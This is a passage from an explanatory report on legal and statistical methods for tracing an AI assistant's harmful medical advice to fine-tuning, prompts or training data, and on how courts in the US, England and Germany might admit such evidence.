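Splitting the 76 equally is a reasonable convention, but it isn't a finding about the companies. Like the stage effect, it doesn't account for the companies' foresight or care, or for which of them could have prevented the harm more cheaply.

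The shares also depend on how the investigator divides up the system. Suppose different firms carried out two rounds of fine-tuning, and neither round had any effect without the other. There are then three participants, each with a Shapley share of 29.3, so the clinic's share falls from 42 even though its prompt and the assistant's answers are unchanged. The investigator might instead count the fine-tuning as one participant and add the base model as a third, because there can be no answers without it. The base model would then have the largest share, 33.3 out of 90, although it gave only 2 harmful answers by itself.

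The law also leaves some causes out when it divides the loss. Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation* includes the example of Brett, who smoked, worked with asbestos and developed lung cancer. Asbestos multiplied his risk by 5, smoking by 12, and the two together by 60. A jury may find that both caused the cancer. If his smoking was negligent, he and the asbestos company share the loss according to their comparative responsibility. If it wasn't, the company bears the whole loss, even though the medical evidence is the same.

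Likewise, if the clinic's instruction to keep answers short was reasonable, the clinic should bear none of the loss in a negligence claim, whatever the instruction's Shapley share. If both companies were careless, a court could consider the strength of each causal connection and the degree of fault. Shapley shares might help the court assess causal strength, as long as the expert also discloses the four original numbers. When English judges divide a loss between liable parties, they must decide what is just and equitable, so they are free to disagree with any calculation. If liability is joint, the patient can recover the full loss before the companies settle how to divide it.

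### Degrees of responsibility

In 2004, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure that allows for causes that fail the but-for test. It starts from a causal model, a description of how each factor in a situation affects the others. Let $N$ be the smallest number of other factors that someone would have to change before the outcome depended on the factor in question. The degree of responsibility is then

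$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote is decisive, so $N$ is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so $N$ is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

The measure is most useful when either component would be enough by itself. Suppose the assistant gave 990 harmful answers in 1,000 with the fine-tuning, with the prompt or with both, and 2 with neither:

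| Measure | Harm mostly needs both components | Either component is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented by removing the fine-tuning | 84 | 0 |
| Prevented by removing the prompt | 80 | 0 |
| Shapley shares | 46 and 42 | 494 and 494 |
| Degree of responsibility for a typical harmful answer | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

An investigator who removed components only one at a time would clear both companies in the right-hand column. The test must therefore include a version with neither component.

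Degrees of responsibility can't be treated as shares of the damages, because they don't have to add up to 1 and they depend on which factors the analyst includes. The basic definition also assumes that everyone knows what would happen under each change, but the investigator has only rates. Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which averages responsibility over the situations a person considered possible beforehand. This is closer to foreseeability, but someone would have to estimate how likely the health company thought its customers were to write particular prompts.

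The measure also suits small problems better than large models. If 1,000 conversations were in the data and any 500 would have been enough to teach the bad habit, each would have a degree of 1/501. In practice, nobody could check all the combinations to find that threshold. Zhang and colleagues mention this difficulty, noting that such theories usually deal with cases like two people throwing rocks at a bottle. Their own method scales better, but it adds up separate effects. If two training stages interacted as the fine-tuning and prompt do here, adding their effects, even if each was measured accurately, would predict that removing both stages prevents 164 harmful answers, when only 88 are preventable.

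### The probability that one answer depended on a component

The results of removing one component are much more useful for estimating how likely it is that the patient's own answer depended on that component. By the same reasoning as in the leaflet test, if her answer was typical of the 90 harmful ones, the probability is at least 84/90, or about 93%, for the fine-tuning and at least 80/90, or about 89%, for the prompt. These probabilities can add up to more than 100% because many answers depended on both components.

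Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity: the chance that a harm would not have happened without the suspected cause, given that both occurred. Without confounding, they show that

$$\text{probability of necessity} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1}{RR}$$

where $RR$ is the relative risk, the rate of harm with the cause divided by the rate without it. For the fine-tuning, $RR$ is 90/6, or 15.

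The two sides are equal only if the cause never prevents the harm, which may well be false for fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the model gives 6 harmful answers, and training on the health company's conversations might have corrected some of them. In that case, more than 84 of the 90 harmful answers depended on the fine-tuning, so the true probability is between 93% and 100%. This uncertainty does not weaken the patient's case, because the probability is at least 93%.

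Confounding means that another factor affects both the suspected cause and the harm. It would be a problem if someone only compared complaints from clinics with and without the prompt, since clinics with sicker patients might write different prompts. The investigator can greatly reduce this problem by deciding which version answers each question.

Even a controlled experiment can mislead if it covers the wrong cases. In an invented lawsuit, Tian and Pearl describe a trial in which 16 of every 1,000 patients given a drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. This suggests only a 12.5% chance that the drug caused a user's death. Among people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users died. The combined figures imply that every user who died would have survived without the drug, because the terminally ill patients had avoided it.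 This contrived example shows why an average over many drug questions may be poor evidence about one patient.

In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) give an example in which 24 people develop leukaemia within 20 years of exposure to radiation, 6 more than would have done so otherwise. The radiation might have given six people a cancer they would never have had, in which case it caused a quarter of the cases. Or it might have brought every case forward by five years, in which case it contributed to all 24. Both explanations give the same number of extra cases, so statistics alone can't settle which is right.

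This matters more for the bleeding than for the answer, because warfarin can cause bleeding by itself and the patient might have bled a year later without any ibuprofen. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that courts treat an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise have happened later or not at all. A calculation based only on extra cases can therefore understate the probability of causation.

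Answers can also be more or less harmful, from a clear warning to an outright recommendation. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the calculation to these graded outcomes.

### Doubled risk as a threshold

If the relative risk is 2, the formula gives a minimum of 50%. American courts have often used a threshold based on this in toxic-injury cases. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* quotes a 1982 ruling that a relative risk above 2 satisfied the plaintiff's burden of proof in a case about Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after swine flu vaccination. According to Schachtman Law, a federal appeals court held in a 2009 medical malpractice case that Texas law requires a doubled risk.

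Courts can soundly let plaintiffs succeed by showing a doubled risk if the studies are good and the plaintiff resembles the people in them. Requiring a doubled risk of every plaintiff is harder to defend, because the formula gives only a minimum for the probability of causation. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking, argues that a relative risk below 2 doesn't by itself show that causation is unlikely. The Restatement's comment likewise calls a fixed threshold "usually inappropriate". Other evidence, such as ruling out rival causes, can make a smaller increase in risk sufficient or a larger one insufficient.

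The comment separates general causation, whether a substance can cause a disease, from specific causation, whether it caused this plaintiff's disease. Studies of groups mostly address general causation, because researchers can't expose the same person to a chemical a thousand times. An investigator with a preserved AI system can come close to that kind of repetition, which should make specific causation easier to prove for an AI's answer than for a disease. That advantage largely disappears if only a substitute for the original model is left.

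The patient may also be able to combine contributions that are too small on their own. In one of the comment's illustrations, a worker used solvents from two manufacturers. Neither solvent alone raised her risk enough to prove causation, but the two together did, so both manufacturers are subject to liability. The same reasoning might apply to two careless data sellers if the evidence linked only 35% of the wrong answers to each, but removing both sellers' conversations prevented 70% of them.

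If the evidence shows that only one of the two solvents caused the disease, and the plaintiff can't prove which, the burden of proof can shift to the manufacturers. This could help a patient who knows that one of several careless companies caused a wrong answer but doesn't know which.

### What separate tests miss

Before the harm, neither company would have expected 90 harmful answers. The health company would have found 10 by testing its model without the clinic's prompt, and the clinic would have found 6 by trying its prompt on the base model. Adding the two separate increases to the original 2 predicts 14, and multiplying the relative risks predicts 30.

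In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that this is a general weakness of AI audits. Auditors mostly test a model alone, vary one component, or test a finished application without seeing how its parts interact. They use "cascade" to describe how components alter what reaches the next one. In their example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a model writes a response to the crisis. The employee's passing remark leads to a formal report, even though each component may have worked as intended.

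An audit of the whole application would show that the report was excessive but might not show why. Neumann and Singh therefore want audits that trace data between components and vary their configurations. They support this argument with a review of existing audits but do not measure how often components interact badly. The large interaction in the warfarin example may be unusual.

Hopkins and colleagues provide some experimental evidence, though not from chatbots. They first studied chains in which each company explains only its own model and the last company combines the explanations. Each explanation estimated how small changes in a model's inputs would alter its output. The error in the combined explanation can grow exponentially with the number of models. In simulations with small neural networks, longer and wider chains gave less accurate explanations. People who followed these explanations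 to change a decision, such as a rejected job application, would have had to change more about themselves than a direct explanation of the whole system required. A court shouldn't assume that combining separate reports from the developer, the health company and the clinic gives a reliable account of the assistant.

In their other study, Hopkins and colleagues trained over 10,000 image classifiers to see how an early design choice affects later fine-tuning. They trained base models to recognise birds under different fairness rules, which limited how much a photograph's background could affect the result. They then fine-tuned these models under other rules. Fine-tuning could undo the original rule, but the stricter that rule had been, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in the fine-tuned model. The base model's rule affected this trade-off more than the fine-tuner's rule did.

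Even if the health company proves that it could have removed a harmful behaviour from the base model, the developer's choices may still have limited how good the resulting model could be. The experiments used only one type of small network and one set of bird photographs, so they are too narrow to predict how a language model would behave.

### From the answer to the injury

The percentages so far concern only the answer, but the patient is suing over her bleeding. She also has to show that a proper warning would have changed what she did and that she would then have avoided the injury.

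Suppose there is an 80% chance that she would have left the ibuprofen alone after a warning, and a 70% chance that she would then not have bled. If the links are independent, the probability that her injury depended on each component is:

$$\text{fine-tuning: } \frac{84}{90} \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \approx 52\% \qquad \text{prompt: } \frac{80}{90} \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \approx 49.8\%$$

If the standard is "more likely than not", these figures would narrowly prove the patient's case on causation against the health company and narrowly fail to prove it against the clinic. Courts don't necessarily multiply probabilities in this way, and a judge who considered each link separately would find every link more likely than not for both companies. In either case, the patient's medical records and her account of what she would have done could matter more than another thousand runs of the assistant.

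The claim in *Doull* failed at this point because the jury found that the nurse's mistake made no difference to the outcome. An assistant's wrong answer would likewise cause no injury if the patient had taken the ibuprofen before she asked.

A but-for cause must also be a legal cause, which usually means that the harm was within the foreseeable risks of the careless conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later human act generally breaks the connection only if it is the voluntary act of a responsible person who is highly culpable, usually because they acted intentionally or recklessly, and whose motive didn't come from the defendant. The patient's decision to take the ibuprofen doesn't qualify, because the assistant gave her the reason to take it. A pharmacist who sold it without asking about other medicines was at most negligent, so the companies would probably remain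 liable. If a relative who knew about the danger gave her the tablets to hurt her, that act could break the connection.

The patient's use of warfarin doesn't break the causal connection either. Defendants have to take victims as they find them, including any unusual vulnerability, and she had told the assistant about hers. But if a car hit her on the way to buy the ibuprofen, that injury would be a coincidence and the companies would not be liable for it, even if she left home only because of the assistant's advice.

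## What a court could accept as proof

A judge has to admit the percentages in the patient's case as evidence before they can help her. Later, the judge may have to decide whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient, meaning that a reasonable jury could find for the patient on it. The jury, or a judge sitting alone, then decides whether she has met the standard of proof.

Evidence can be admissible without being sufficient. A court should probably admit the retraining result that linked at least about 35% of the wrong answers to the seller's conversations, because it makes the seller's involvement more likely. But a minimum of 35% is too low for the claim against the seller to succeed without further evidence. The leaflet test, with its minimum of about 83%, could be sufficient to link the leaflet to the answer. A jury could still reject it, perhaps because it doubts that the rebuilt assistant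 matches the one the patient used.

The companies could also face stricter standards than "more likely than not". In California, a plaintiff who wants punitive damages must prove malice, oppression or fraud by "clear and convincing" evidence. Criminal prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and English judges tell juries that they must be sure. Courts don't attach numbers to these standards. But if the patient had died and prosecutors had charged a manager over the leaflet, a minimum of 83% would leave up to a one-in-six chance that the assistant would have given the same answer anyway, and few jurors should feel sure on that evidence alone.

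### Rule 702 and the *Daubert* case

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party offering an expert must show the judge that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

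The words "more likely than not" entered the rule in December 2023. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been leaving these requirements to the jury as questions of how much weight to give the testimony. The standard here applies to the expert's method, not to the disputed fact, so a judge who finds that swap tests are more likely than not reliable hasn't found that the leaflet caused the answer.

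Federal courts judge reliability using factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. The factors are whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has gone through peer review, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant experts generally accept it. Judges use these factors as a guide rather than a checklist. In 1999 the Court held that the judge's duty to check reliability covers all expert testimony, including that of engineers.

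State courts have their own rules. California, where the ChatGPT cases are pending, requires general acceptance for new scientific techniques under *People v. Kelly* (1976), which would make influence scores harder to introduce there.

Deployment logs and provenance records mostly avoid these tests, because a record isn't an opinion. The party offering a record needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it authentic. A written certificate can often replace a live witness, including for a copy whose hash matches the original. The hearsay rule may also apply to anything a person wrote, though it has an exception for routine business records. Rule 702 becomes relevant when someone interprets the record. For example, an engineer gives an expert opinion by testifying that a gap in the log means the look-up of the patient's medicines failed.

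### Applying the factors

The swap test does well on **testing** because it is itself an experiment, which the opposing expert can rerun if the clinic preserved the configuration. The expert can also rerun a checkpoint comparison if both sides can use the base and fine-tuned models. An opponent can test a provenance record by repeating the logged training steps, and a deployment log by comparing it with another company's copy. Influence scores for fine-tuning predict what retraining would show, so an expert who could have retrained the model but didn't should expect tough questioning. Retraining isn't a realistic way to check influence scores for pretraining, and a proper test of membership inference on an old forum post isn't realistic either.

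The methods rank differently on peer review. Researchers have published on influence functions for decades, whereas no journal is likely to publish a swap test on one clinic's leaflet. The Supreme Court said in *Daubert* that some propositions are too particular or too new for publication, so a judge shouldn't count the lack of publication against the swap test. A long list of papers also shouldn't be enough to admit an influence score, because much of that literature, like the literature on membership inference, reports when the method fails.

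The error rate is probably the most difficult factor for attribution. Swap tests and checkpoint comparisons both come with an interval for sampling error, but one pair of checkpoints can't show how much the result would vary between training runs. Logs have no general error rate, but an engineer can look for missing entries and compare clocks. For provenance records, an expert can calculate the chance of missing an altered training step. Membership inference has a known false-positive rate only where someone made a random choice in advance.

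A court needs to know an influence method's error rate, meaning how often an expert using it blames a supplier whose data made no difference. Influence scores usually come with a correlation instead, and as the invented five-block example showed, even a fairly high correlation doesn't give that rate.

Standards are weak for almost every method except hashing, digital signatures and time stamps. Swap tests and checkpoint comparisons have no agreed protocol, although the ordinary rules for controlled experiments, such as defining a harmful reply in advance, cover most of what matters. Experts in membership inference choose their own comparison texts. Experts who calculate influence scores choose the method and the behaviour to test, and either choice can change which supplier ranks as most influential.

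As for general acceptance, nobody seriously disputes that logs can record events or that changing one component at a time is a sound way to find a cause. Checkpoint comparisons use the same logic. Replaying a training record is newer, but recalculating a logged step is uncontroversial. Researchers accept influence functions as a tool for studying models, but not necessarily as proof of who caused an injury. They disagree about whether membership inference can prove anything about a particular text.

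An expert can also apply a good method badly. A swap test on next month's model may fail the rule's last requirement, and so may an influence formula that assumes plain gradient descent when the company used AdamW. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. An expert would leave such a gap by concluding that conversations caused the bleeding because they have high scores.

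A careful federal judge would probably admit a well-run swap test or checkpoint comparison and exclude membership inference about an ordinary forum post. Rulings on influence scores are harder to predict. A judge might admit them to explain why the expert chose certain conversations for retraining, but refuse to let the expert present the scores themselves as proof of cause.

### Proposed Rule 707

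Rule 702 applies to witnesses, but a party might offer an AI system's output without an expert. For example, a technician could run a face-recognition program and print the result without knowing how reliable it is. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has spent three years considering how to handle such evidence. It didn't want to amend Rule 702 again so soon, so it drafted a new Rule 707.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended publishing the draft for comment. The Standing Committee, which supervises the drafting committees, agreed that June. The Justice Department cast the only vote against, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*. The published version applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave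 it, with an exception for simple scientific instruments.

The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The objections pulled in different directions:

- The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, as LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports.
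- The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, thought it could make location data and surveillance footage harder to use. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* also relays the opposite complaint, that the rule was too narrow because it covered only evidence that a party admits came from AI.
- In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), the group argued that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence.
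- Some commenters considered the rule premature. A witness quoted in U.S. Courts' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) had searched the case law and found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert.

The federal public defenders disagreed with the last point and told the committee that such evidence was already appearing in their cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers also wanted the rule, so that parties could not use AI to avoid the safeguards for human experts (*Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*).

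The committee then prepared a revised draft, which replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", drops the exception for instruments and requires reasonable notice to the other side. The party offering the output must meet the same four requirements as under Rule 702 and ordinarily needs an expert to do so. In exceptional circumstances the judge may rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft doesn't apply to facts a court can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps, an example from the committee's discussion.

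On 7 May 2026, the members unanimously decided to discuss this version further in the autumn with technical experts and practising lawyers. The changes were also large enough to require another round of public comment. The committee therefore sent the draft to the Standing Committee's meeting of 3–4 June only for information and recommended no action. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

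Before the committee's autumn meeting in Boston on 15 October, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a defence-side group, asked it in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to consider whether a party can properly challenge AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. A rule now looks unlikely. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 707 remains a draft that no court has to follow.

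### Why attribution scores already fall under Rule 702

The delay makes little difference to an expert who presents influence scores. Furman's report confirms that Rule 702 applies when a testifying expert uses AI to reach a conclusion. The health company's expert would give the opinion that the seller's conversations caused the answer, based partly on the scores. The judge would have to examine how the expert produced the scores, whether or not the software counts as AI.

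If the company instead had a records clerk submit a printed attribution report, the report would fall into the gap that Rule 707 was meant to close. Andrea Roth, a law professor who advised the committee, warned that judges can currently admit a machine's analytical conclusions through such a witness without applying Rule 702. The Justice Department answered that judges can already insist on an expert. Judges should require one here, because a clerk can't explain why the software ranked one conversation above another.

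Nicole Owens, a federal defender, told the committee that software that copies the contents of a phone may need no expert, but an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or relationships is doing an expert's work. In the warfarin case, the log is like the phone copy and the influence scores are like the pattern search. The assistant's reply needs no expert either, because the patient offers it to show what the assistant told her, not to prove that ibuprofen is safe. But if an AI model marks the replies in a swap test as harmful or harmless, the expert has to defend the model's accuracy, preferably by comparing a sample of its marks with clinicians' marks.

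Judges could also use the criteria in the draft's explanatory note, even if the rule never takes effect. These include whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party had access to it. Under the note, courts would usually exclude evidence if nobody can explain how the system reached its result, unless validation studies show a low error rate. A developer that offers attribution scores but refuses access to the weights would do badly on most of these criteria.

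A companion draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), could make the patient's own evidence harder to authenticate. At present, she could authenticate a screenshot of the chat by testifying that it shows what she saw. Under the draft, if the clinic produced enough evidence that she had faked the screenshot with generative AI, she would have to prove that it was more likely than not genuine. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a witness's word would not ordinarily be enough at that stage, so the outcome may depend on who holds the file's history, which here is the clinic. The committee hasn't approved this draft either, and only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had encountered a deepfake challenge.

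### No court ruling on influence scores

As of early December 2026, no published decision appears to involve a party offering influence functions, or similar data-attribution scores, as evidence of what caused a model's output. Parties may have used them in arbitration, sealed filings or settlement talks, which leave no public ruling. The closest decisions, such as *GEMA v. OpenAI*, concern memorised text. They address what a model contains or reproduces, not which training examples caused an injury.

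The first judge to consider the question will have no direct precedent. That case may well be a contract dispute between two companies, since companies are more likely than an injured person to have the model's weights and training data.

### How fingerprint examiners came to measure their errors

When courts admit a method before anyone has measured its errors, they can go on trusting it for decades, as they did with fingerprints. American courts have accepted fingerprint evidence since 1911. For most of the following century, examiners claimed that the method was infallible, and judges relied on its long use and on the belief that no two people share a fingerprint. Even if that belief is true, an examiner can misread a smudged print.

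*Daubert* gave defendants a reason to ask for error rates. In January 2002, Judge Louis Pollak in Philadelphia ruled that examiners could not tell a jury that two fingerprints matched, partly because the error rate was unknown. He reversed himself two months later. In 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, after its examiners matched his print to one from the Madrid train bombings. An independent, court-appointed expert agreed. Spanish police then matched the print to another man, and the FBI apologised.

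In 2009 the National Academy of Sciences criticised the lack of research on fingerprint comparison. Two years later, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues published a large test in which 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints whose source the researchers knew. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons of prints from different people and missed 7.5% of the true matches. In 2016 President Obama's council of science advisers accepted the method as valid but wanted juries to hear the error rates. Allowing for chance, it calculated that false matches could be as frequent as 1 in 306 based on the 2011 study, and 1 in 18 based on a smaller one in Miami.

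These studies tested how well examiners performed, not just the theory behind their work, and someone could test data attribution the same way. The organisers would fine-tune several hundred models on conversations from five suppliers, establish by retraining which supplier's data caused a harmful habit, and ask experts to name the supplier without seeing those results. They would include some models for which no supplier was responsible, to measure how often experts accuse an innocent one. If an expert made no mistakes in 60 trials, the true error rate could still be about 5%. Matching the 1 in 306 would take about 920 trials without a mistake, which would be expensive but possible for small fine-tuned models. Such a study wouldn't support claims about pretraining, just as a test on clear prints shows little about how well examiners read smudged ones.

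### England: duties on experts and a presumption about computers

English civil courts have no close equivalent of *Daubert*, but a party needs the court's permission to use an expert, and the court allows only evidence reasonably required to resolve the case. An expert's duty to the court overrides their duty to whoever pays them. Where specialists disagree, experts must summarise the range of opinion in their reports and give reasons for their own view. The health company's expert would therefore have to disclose that other researchers doubt influence functions, and couldn't properly leave out training runs that pointed to a different supplier. The judge may order the experts to meet and list their disagreements, or appoint a single expert for both sides.

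Most arguments about reliability therefore concern how much weight the evidence deserves, and are usually heard by a judge without a jury. Criminal courts are closer to the American approach. The government declined to adopt a statutory reliability test that the Law Commission proposed in 2011, but since 2014 a practice direction has listed similar factors, including the quality of the data and the margin of uncertainty. In *R v T* (2010), the Court of Appeal quashed a murder conviction after an expert had assessed a shoe print using a formula without sufficiently reliable figures. Many forensic scientists thought the court had misunderstood the statistics, but lawyers are still likely to cite the case against an expert who uses an elaborate attribution formula with no measured error rate.

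English judges are also wary of proof by elimination. In *The Popi M* (1985), a ship sank in calm water, and the trial judge accepted the owners' theory of a collision with a submarine because he had rejected the alternative. The House of Lords held that he could have found that neither explanation was proved. Ruling out the prompt and the leaflet may therefore not be enough to prove that training was to blame. The patient would have a stronger case with a checkpoint comparison that directly implicates training.

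The main issue with logs is the common-law presumption that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Until 2000, anyone who relied on computer evidence in a criminal case had to prove that the machine was working properly. After Parliament repealed that requirement, the Post Office continued to prosecute branch managers over shortfalls reported by its Horizon accounting system. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon. In 2019 the High Court found that the system had contained bugs that could create false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions.

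The managers found the presumption hard to rebut because others held the evidence of faults. Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, kept a log of known errors, and the Post Office at first resisted disclosing it in the civil case. A patient challenging a clinic's logs could face a similar difficulty. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases. It suggested that any change exclude material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs, which is close to the distinction Owens drew.

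The presumption that a machine was working properly should not help anyone who offers influence scores as evidence. It traditionally covers instruments known to be usually reliable, and attribution software has no such reputation. It also wouldn't show that an AI assistant's advice was correct, since a model can run as designed and still give wrong advice about warfarin.

### Germany: the court's own expert

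If the clinic is in Munich, the judge will normally choose the expert and direct the work. The parties can comment on the choice, challenge an expert for bias and question them. An expert chosen by the court has less incentive to try several attribution methods and present the one that suits a client. But specialists who can fine-tune and test a large model are scarce, and many have worked for the companies involved. The judge may not notice a mistake by the court's expert, but the parties can submit reports from their own experts, and the court has to deal with any serious contradiction.

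German judges evaluate evidence freely, with no formal rules about what each kind is worth. They still refuse evidence that is wholly unsuitable, and in 1998 the Federal Court of Justice put the main form of lie-detector test in this category. The following year it required psychologists who assess a witness's credibility to assume that the statement is untrue until that assumption no longer fits the facts. A German judge could likewise tell an attribution expert to assume that the seller's conversations had no effect until retraining shows otherwise.

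In the 1970 Anastasia case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice described the country's higher standard of proof as a degree of certainty, usable in practical life, that silences doubt without excluding it completely. Even the leaflet test's 83% might not meet that standard without other evidence, although the presumptions in the new product liability rules could help the patient against the companies that sold the assistant.

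A German court can appoint an expert before any lawsuit begins if evidence is at risk of disappearing, which is a considerable advantage in AI cases. The patient could ask the court to have the assistant tested before the clinic or its suppliers replace the model.

### Which evidence could meet the civil standard

The ratings in the table are an assessment, not a summary of court rulings. They apply the "more likely than not" standard to the proposition in the second column, not to the whole claim. The patient would still have to prove her injury and whatever else the law requires, such as carelessness.

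"Alone" means the other side can check the evidence and it bears directly on the proposition, though a witness usually still has to explain it. The checkpoint comparison is rated "alone" because, in the earlier example, the base model gave the wrong answer in 2% of runs and the fine-tuned model in 23%, so at least 91% of the wrong answers depended on the fine-tuning. "With corroboration" means the result depends on something the test can't establish, such as whether a company's record was honest. "Not yet" means nobody knows how often the method would blame the wrong party. A German court would probably want corroboration for several items rated "alone", and a criminal court for nearly all of them.

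| Kind of evidence | Proposition it can support | Strongest objection | Could it meet the civil standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment logs, copied promptly | What the assistant received and replied | The company may have changed or omitted entries | Alone, if complete or if a second copy matches |
| Swap test on the original model and configuration | The answer would probably have been different with another leaflet or prompt | The reruns may not match the conditions on the day | Alone, if the effect is large |
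| Swap test on a substitute model | The same | The substitute may respond differently | With corroboration, such as old conversations showing similar errors |
| Checkpoint comparison | Fine-tuning was a cause of the answer | The base model may be a cause too, and careful fine-tuning might have had the same effect | Alone for cause; with corroboration for carelessness |
| Provenance record sealed before the dispute | Which data, settings and parent model the company used | The record may have been false from the start | With corroboration; a full replay of a short fine-tuning run could provide it |
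| Long, unpredictable text recovered from the model | The text was in the training data | It may have come from another copy | Alone for presence in the data, but not for cause |
| Membership inference on ordinary text | The same | No valid false-positive rate | Not yet; a sentence planted at random in advance is an exception |
| Influence scores for fine-tuning, without retraining | Particular examples caused the answer | The error rate is unknown, and the expert chooses the method | Not yet |
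| Influence scores for fine-tuning, confirmed by repeated retraining | A supplier's data caused the answer | The data may account for only a minority of wrong answers | With corroboration; the retraining could be enough alone if it prevents well over half of them |
| Influence scores for pretraining data | A web page or data supplier caused the answer | Nobody can realistically check them by retraining | Not yet |

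## What investigators and regulators can act on

Even when influence scores are too weak for a judge to accept as proof of cause, they can still be useful, because many decisions about an AI system don't require proof. An investigator may only need to choose the next test. A regulator may want the clinic to correct its leaflet this week, and if that decision turns out to be wrong, it is much easier to reverse than a court's judgment.

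The order of tests should depend on how long each one takes as well as how likely each cause is. In the earlier example, there was a 45% chance that fine-tuning alone produced the ibuprofen answer and a 35% chance that the leaflet did. Suppose the leaflet test takes one day and the fine-tuning comparison takes ten, mostly because of disputes over access to the weights. An investigator who stops on finding the cause needs 7.5 days on average when starting with the leaflet (1 + 0.65 × 10) and about 10.6 when starting with the fine-tuning (10 + 0.55 × 1). The leaflet should therefore be tested first, even though it is the less likely cause. If both might have contributed, the investigator has to run both tests anyway, but starting with the leaflet still gives a first result nine days sooner.

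Similar reasoning applies to corrections. If 200 patients a month ask about the two drugs, and the old leaflet raises the rate of dangerous answers by 19 percentage points, correcting it would prevent 38 dangerous answers a month. Even if there is only a 35% chance that the leaflet has this effect, an hour spent correcting it would prevent about 13 a month on average. Shutting down the assistant should require better evidence, since patients would also lose its correct answers. The main risks of correcting the leaflet early are that everyone stops looking for other causes or that the clinic throws away the old version.

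### From a lead to a sanction

The ratings below are a proposal, not a legal test.

| Level | What it requires | Technical results at this level | What an authority could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | A reason to look somewhere | Influence scores without retraining; membership inference on ordinary text; a match between two models' answers; a single replay | Secure records, request documents, choose the next test |
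| Working hypothesis | An explanation that has survived a test capable of refuting it | A swap test on a substitute model; one or two retraining runs without the suspected data | Order a temporary correction, warn users, demand access to the model |
| Finding that supports a sanction | A repeatable result on the original system, after tests of the main rival explanations and a reply from the company | A swap test or checkpoint comparison with a large effect; repeated retraining that prevents most of the harmful answers; a full replay of a short fine-tuning run | Impose a fine, a lasting correction or a recall, if the company also broke a rule |

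A high influence score for the seller's conversations would be a lead. If retraining without those conversations made the wrong answers rarer, the lead would become a working hypothesis. OpenAI's explanation of the goblins is also a working hypothesis, since the company published no training run without the suspect reward. xAI's account of Grok is harder to classify because it includes no rates.

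EU law already distinguishes between temporary measures and fines. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can order urgent interim measures against a model's developer on a prima facie finding (one made on first examination) that it broke the AI Act. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Interim measures can include keeping a model off the market, a severe step that a working hypothesis justifies only if the danger is serious.

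Many sanctions don't depend on tracing harmful behaviour to its source. The European Commission can fine a developer for missing documentation or for giving it a misleading answer, even if no one was harmed.

### How aviation separates causes from blame

Aviation investigators have spent decades finding causes without deciding who is liable. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets the international rules, makes preventing further accidents the sole objective of an accident investigation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates and recommends changes, but it can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Those powers belong to a separate regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration.

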